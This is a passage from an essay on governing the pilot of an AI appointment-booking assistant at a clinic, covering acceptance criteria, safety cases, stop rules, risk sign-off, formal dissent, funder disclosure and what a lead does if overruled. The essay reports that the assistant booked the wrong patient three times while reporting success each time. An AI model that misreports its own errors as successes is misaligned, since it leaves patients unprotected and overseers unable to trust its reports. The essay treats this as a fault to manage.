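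Receptionists make mistakes too, and the other patients never agreed to those either. The lead should ask the clinic to check 2,000 of its past bookings. If receptionists booked the wrong patient six times, the assistant might be an improvement, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Someone may also notice a receptionist's mistake while the patient is still on the phone, whereas the assistant tells the patient that nothing is wrong.

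The calculation is still useful for choosing between options that already protect the people outside the pilot. Here it shows that protecting them requires little sacrifice, so leaving them unprotected is very hard to justify.

### The acceptance criteria

Three months earlier, the lead and the clinic agreed that the assistant could book alone only after it made 2,000 trial bookings without booking the wrong patient. The assistant failed that test. The chief executive now proposes a criterion of "at least 99.5% correct", which would allow up to ten of the 2,000 bookings to be wrong.

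Fixing a criterion in advance makes this kind of change visible. NASA (2024) requires a project seeking relief from a requirement to give its reasons and evaluate the risk. The organisation that set the requirement normally decides, and the approved request stays in the project's records. Under a similar rule, the start-up could not lower the standard without the clinic's agreement.

The procedure becomes a formality when everyone expects the answer to be yes, as with the launch constraint that NASA waived for six shuttle flights in a row. But changing a criterion isn't always wrong, because the original may have been stricter than necessary. A good test is whether the clinic would have accepted the new figure three months ago, before anyone knew the result.

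The lead's own proposal deserves the same suspicion, because she is also introducing a new criterion ten days before the launch. The receptionists must now catch all 60 planted errors. Her position is better because the old criterion still applies to unsupervised booking. She has also set the new one before the rehearsal, so she cannot decide afterwards that catching 58 is enough.

### The safety case

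ELFT's *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022), from an NHS trust in east London, calls for a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The clinic's could fit in one paragraph:

> The assistant is safe enough to spend ten weeks suggesting appointments for 500 adult patients at this clinic. It sometimes selects the wrong patient, and we do not know why. It cannot create an appointment; a receptionist does that after comparing the suggestion with the name and date of birth the patient typed. In rehearsal, receptionists caught 60 of 60 planted errors. This case does not cover urgent referrals, other clinics or unsupervised booking.

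The lead can include the sentence about the rehearsal only if it turns out to be true. Writing the case forces her to connect each piece of evidence to a particular use, which makes it harder for someone to extend the pilot to another clinic in July.

A safety case becomes a formality when a team writes it after deciding to launch and then looks only for supporting evidence. The remedy is to have someone with no stake in the launch date look for flaws in the argument. NHS organisations have a Clinical Safety Officer, and ELFT's policy requires that officer to be a registered clinician. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says the officer's work can include judging the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted. The NHS standards were under review in 2026, and a consultation closed on 11 September, so a real project lead should check the current versions.

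An outside reviewer's approval does not relieve anyone else of responsibility. According to NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, its safety group endorsed the way one programme had managed risk but explicitly left the risk itself with the manufacturer and the organisation using the product.

### The stop rule

> Receptionists stop using the assistant the same day if a wrong booking reaches any patient, or if they catch three wrong bookings in one week. Explaining the errors does not cancel the stop. The Clinical Safety Officer reviews the evidence, then decides whether to restart.

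The limit of three is based on the trial's error rate of 0.15%. At that rate, with 200 bookings a week, receptionists would catch three or more errors in a week only about once in 280 weeks, so three would strongly suggest that the assistant is doing worse than it did in the trial. A limit of two would stop the pilot unnecessarily about 30% of the time.

A stop rule prevents an argument about whether to switch off the assistant when things are going wrong, but it only works if someone counts the errors and the clinic can manage without the assistant. The receptionists should practise switching the assistant off once before the launch, with enough staff on the phones to take over.

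### Accepting the remaining risk

If the receptionists miss fewer than 5% of wrong bookings, even nine errors would lead to an expected 0.45 wrong bookings that reach patients. Someone has to accept that risk for the clinic. At RDaSH, another NHS trust, whoever authorises a health IT system also accepts any remaining clinical risk on behalf of the organisation. The clinic's medical director could sign this:

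> I have read anomaly A-17. On behalf of the clinic, I accept the risk that a receptionist will miss a wrong booking during this pilot. A patient could then go without treatment, or a stranger could learn why a patient is coming in. My acceptance ends after ten weeks, or as soon as the stop rule applies.

The signature prevents the situation at Uber, where nobody could say who had accepted the danger of using one operator. It works only if the signer understands the risk. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk of more failures on the crewed flight without resolving the overheating problem behind them. According to The Space Review, the investigation concluded that this had effectively mischaracterised the severity of the risk. On the crewed flight, five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not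 move forward.

Whoever signs should also have little to gain from keeping the test date. NASA has acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts influenced its engineering decisions on Starliner. The start-up's chief executive has a similar conflict of interest, so his signature alone would not be enough.

### Formal dissent

NASA created its dissent procedure after some objections had failed to reach decision-makers, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. Under NASA's directive, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. If there is time, both sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told it exists. The managers record their decision and give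 it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

The best part of this procedure is that the lead and the chief executive write down the agreed facts together. They could probably agree within an hour that the assistant had made three errors, that nobody knew the cause, and that confirmation would cost £600. Their disagreement would then look much smaller, and a board member could understand it quickly. A start-up has few levels of management, so the document could go to the chair of the board, with a copy to the clinic's safety officer. One page is enough. NASA's *Guidelines for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) warns that much of the formality in its own investigations is too burdensome for simple cases.

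A dissent procedure fails if people are afraid to use it or don't bother. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe disputes at a NASA centre that drag on because people still strongly disagree with a programme's decision to accept a risk, but nobody has filed a dissent. They also point out that someone can delay a decision just by threatening to file one.

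The procedure existed when Starliner flew, but people still argued bitterly over how to bring the crew home. Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had with Challenger, and one compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". Another official said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution", the journalist Joey Roulette reported. NASA eventually chose the safer way home. At the start-up, the chair could make dissent easier by asking each engineer, before the decision, which of the three options they would choose.

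### The message to the funder

> The assistant is not ready to book appointments by itself. In 2,000 trial bookings, it chose the wrong patient three times and reported success each time. We do not yet know why. In live use, this error could leave someone without treatment. We can still start with 500 patients on 11 June if a receptionist confirms every booking and this check passes a rehearsal on 8 June. Would you accept this as meeting the condition for the next payment? If not, we can show you the assistant working on past requests on 11 June, but we would need until 2 July to look for the cause and test a repair. I cannot promise that we will find the cause by then.

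This prevents the funder from learning about the fault after the money has arrived, which could end the relationship and might count as deception. It also gives the funder a choice. Funders often set a date because they want evidence of progress, and a supervised pilot may be good enough.

If the lead wrote that the assistant had achieved "99.85% accuracy in pre-launch validation", the statement would be true, but the message would become a formality because most readers would take it as good news. She should send the message on 1 June, because a warning on 10 June would leave the funder no time to change the condition.

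### If the lead is overruled

Her response should depend on which option the chief executive chooses. If he chooses the demonstration or the delay, she may think he is wasting money, but neither option endangers patients, so she should state her objection once and then help. This is the second of NASA's three choices.

If he orders the assistant to go live without confirmation, she should raise a formal dissent that day and ask him to put the order in writing under his own name. She should not sign the safety case, because it would no longer be true. She should also make sure the clinic's safety officer has read the anomaly entry. The clinic cannot accept a risk it doesn't know about, and it can refuse the assistant permission to create appointments.

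The chief executive may tell her to keep the fault from the clinic. She should refuse and tell the safety officer, even though she could lose her job. The clinic is the company's client and is responsible for the patients. If she can, she should ask a lawyer before 11 June how far whistleblower law would protect her.

The hardest case is when the clinic knows about the fault and still agrees to launch without confirmation. The clinic has more right than the start-up to make that decision, and it may know that its own receptionists make more mistakes. The lead could reasonably stay to limit the harm, for example by comparing every booking with the original request each night and phoning anyone affected. She could also reasonably decline to take part, particularly if nobody plans to tell the patients. If she stays, she should keep her dissent on the record and describe the launch accurately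 to anyone who asks.
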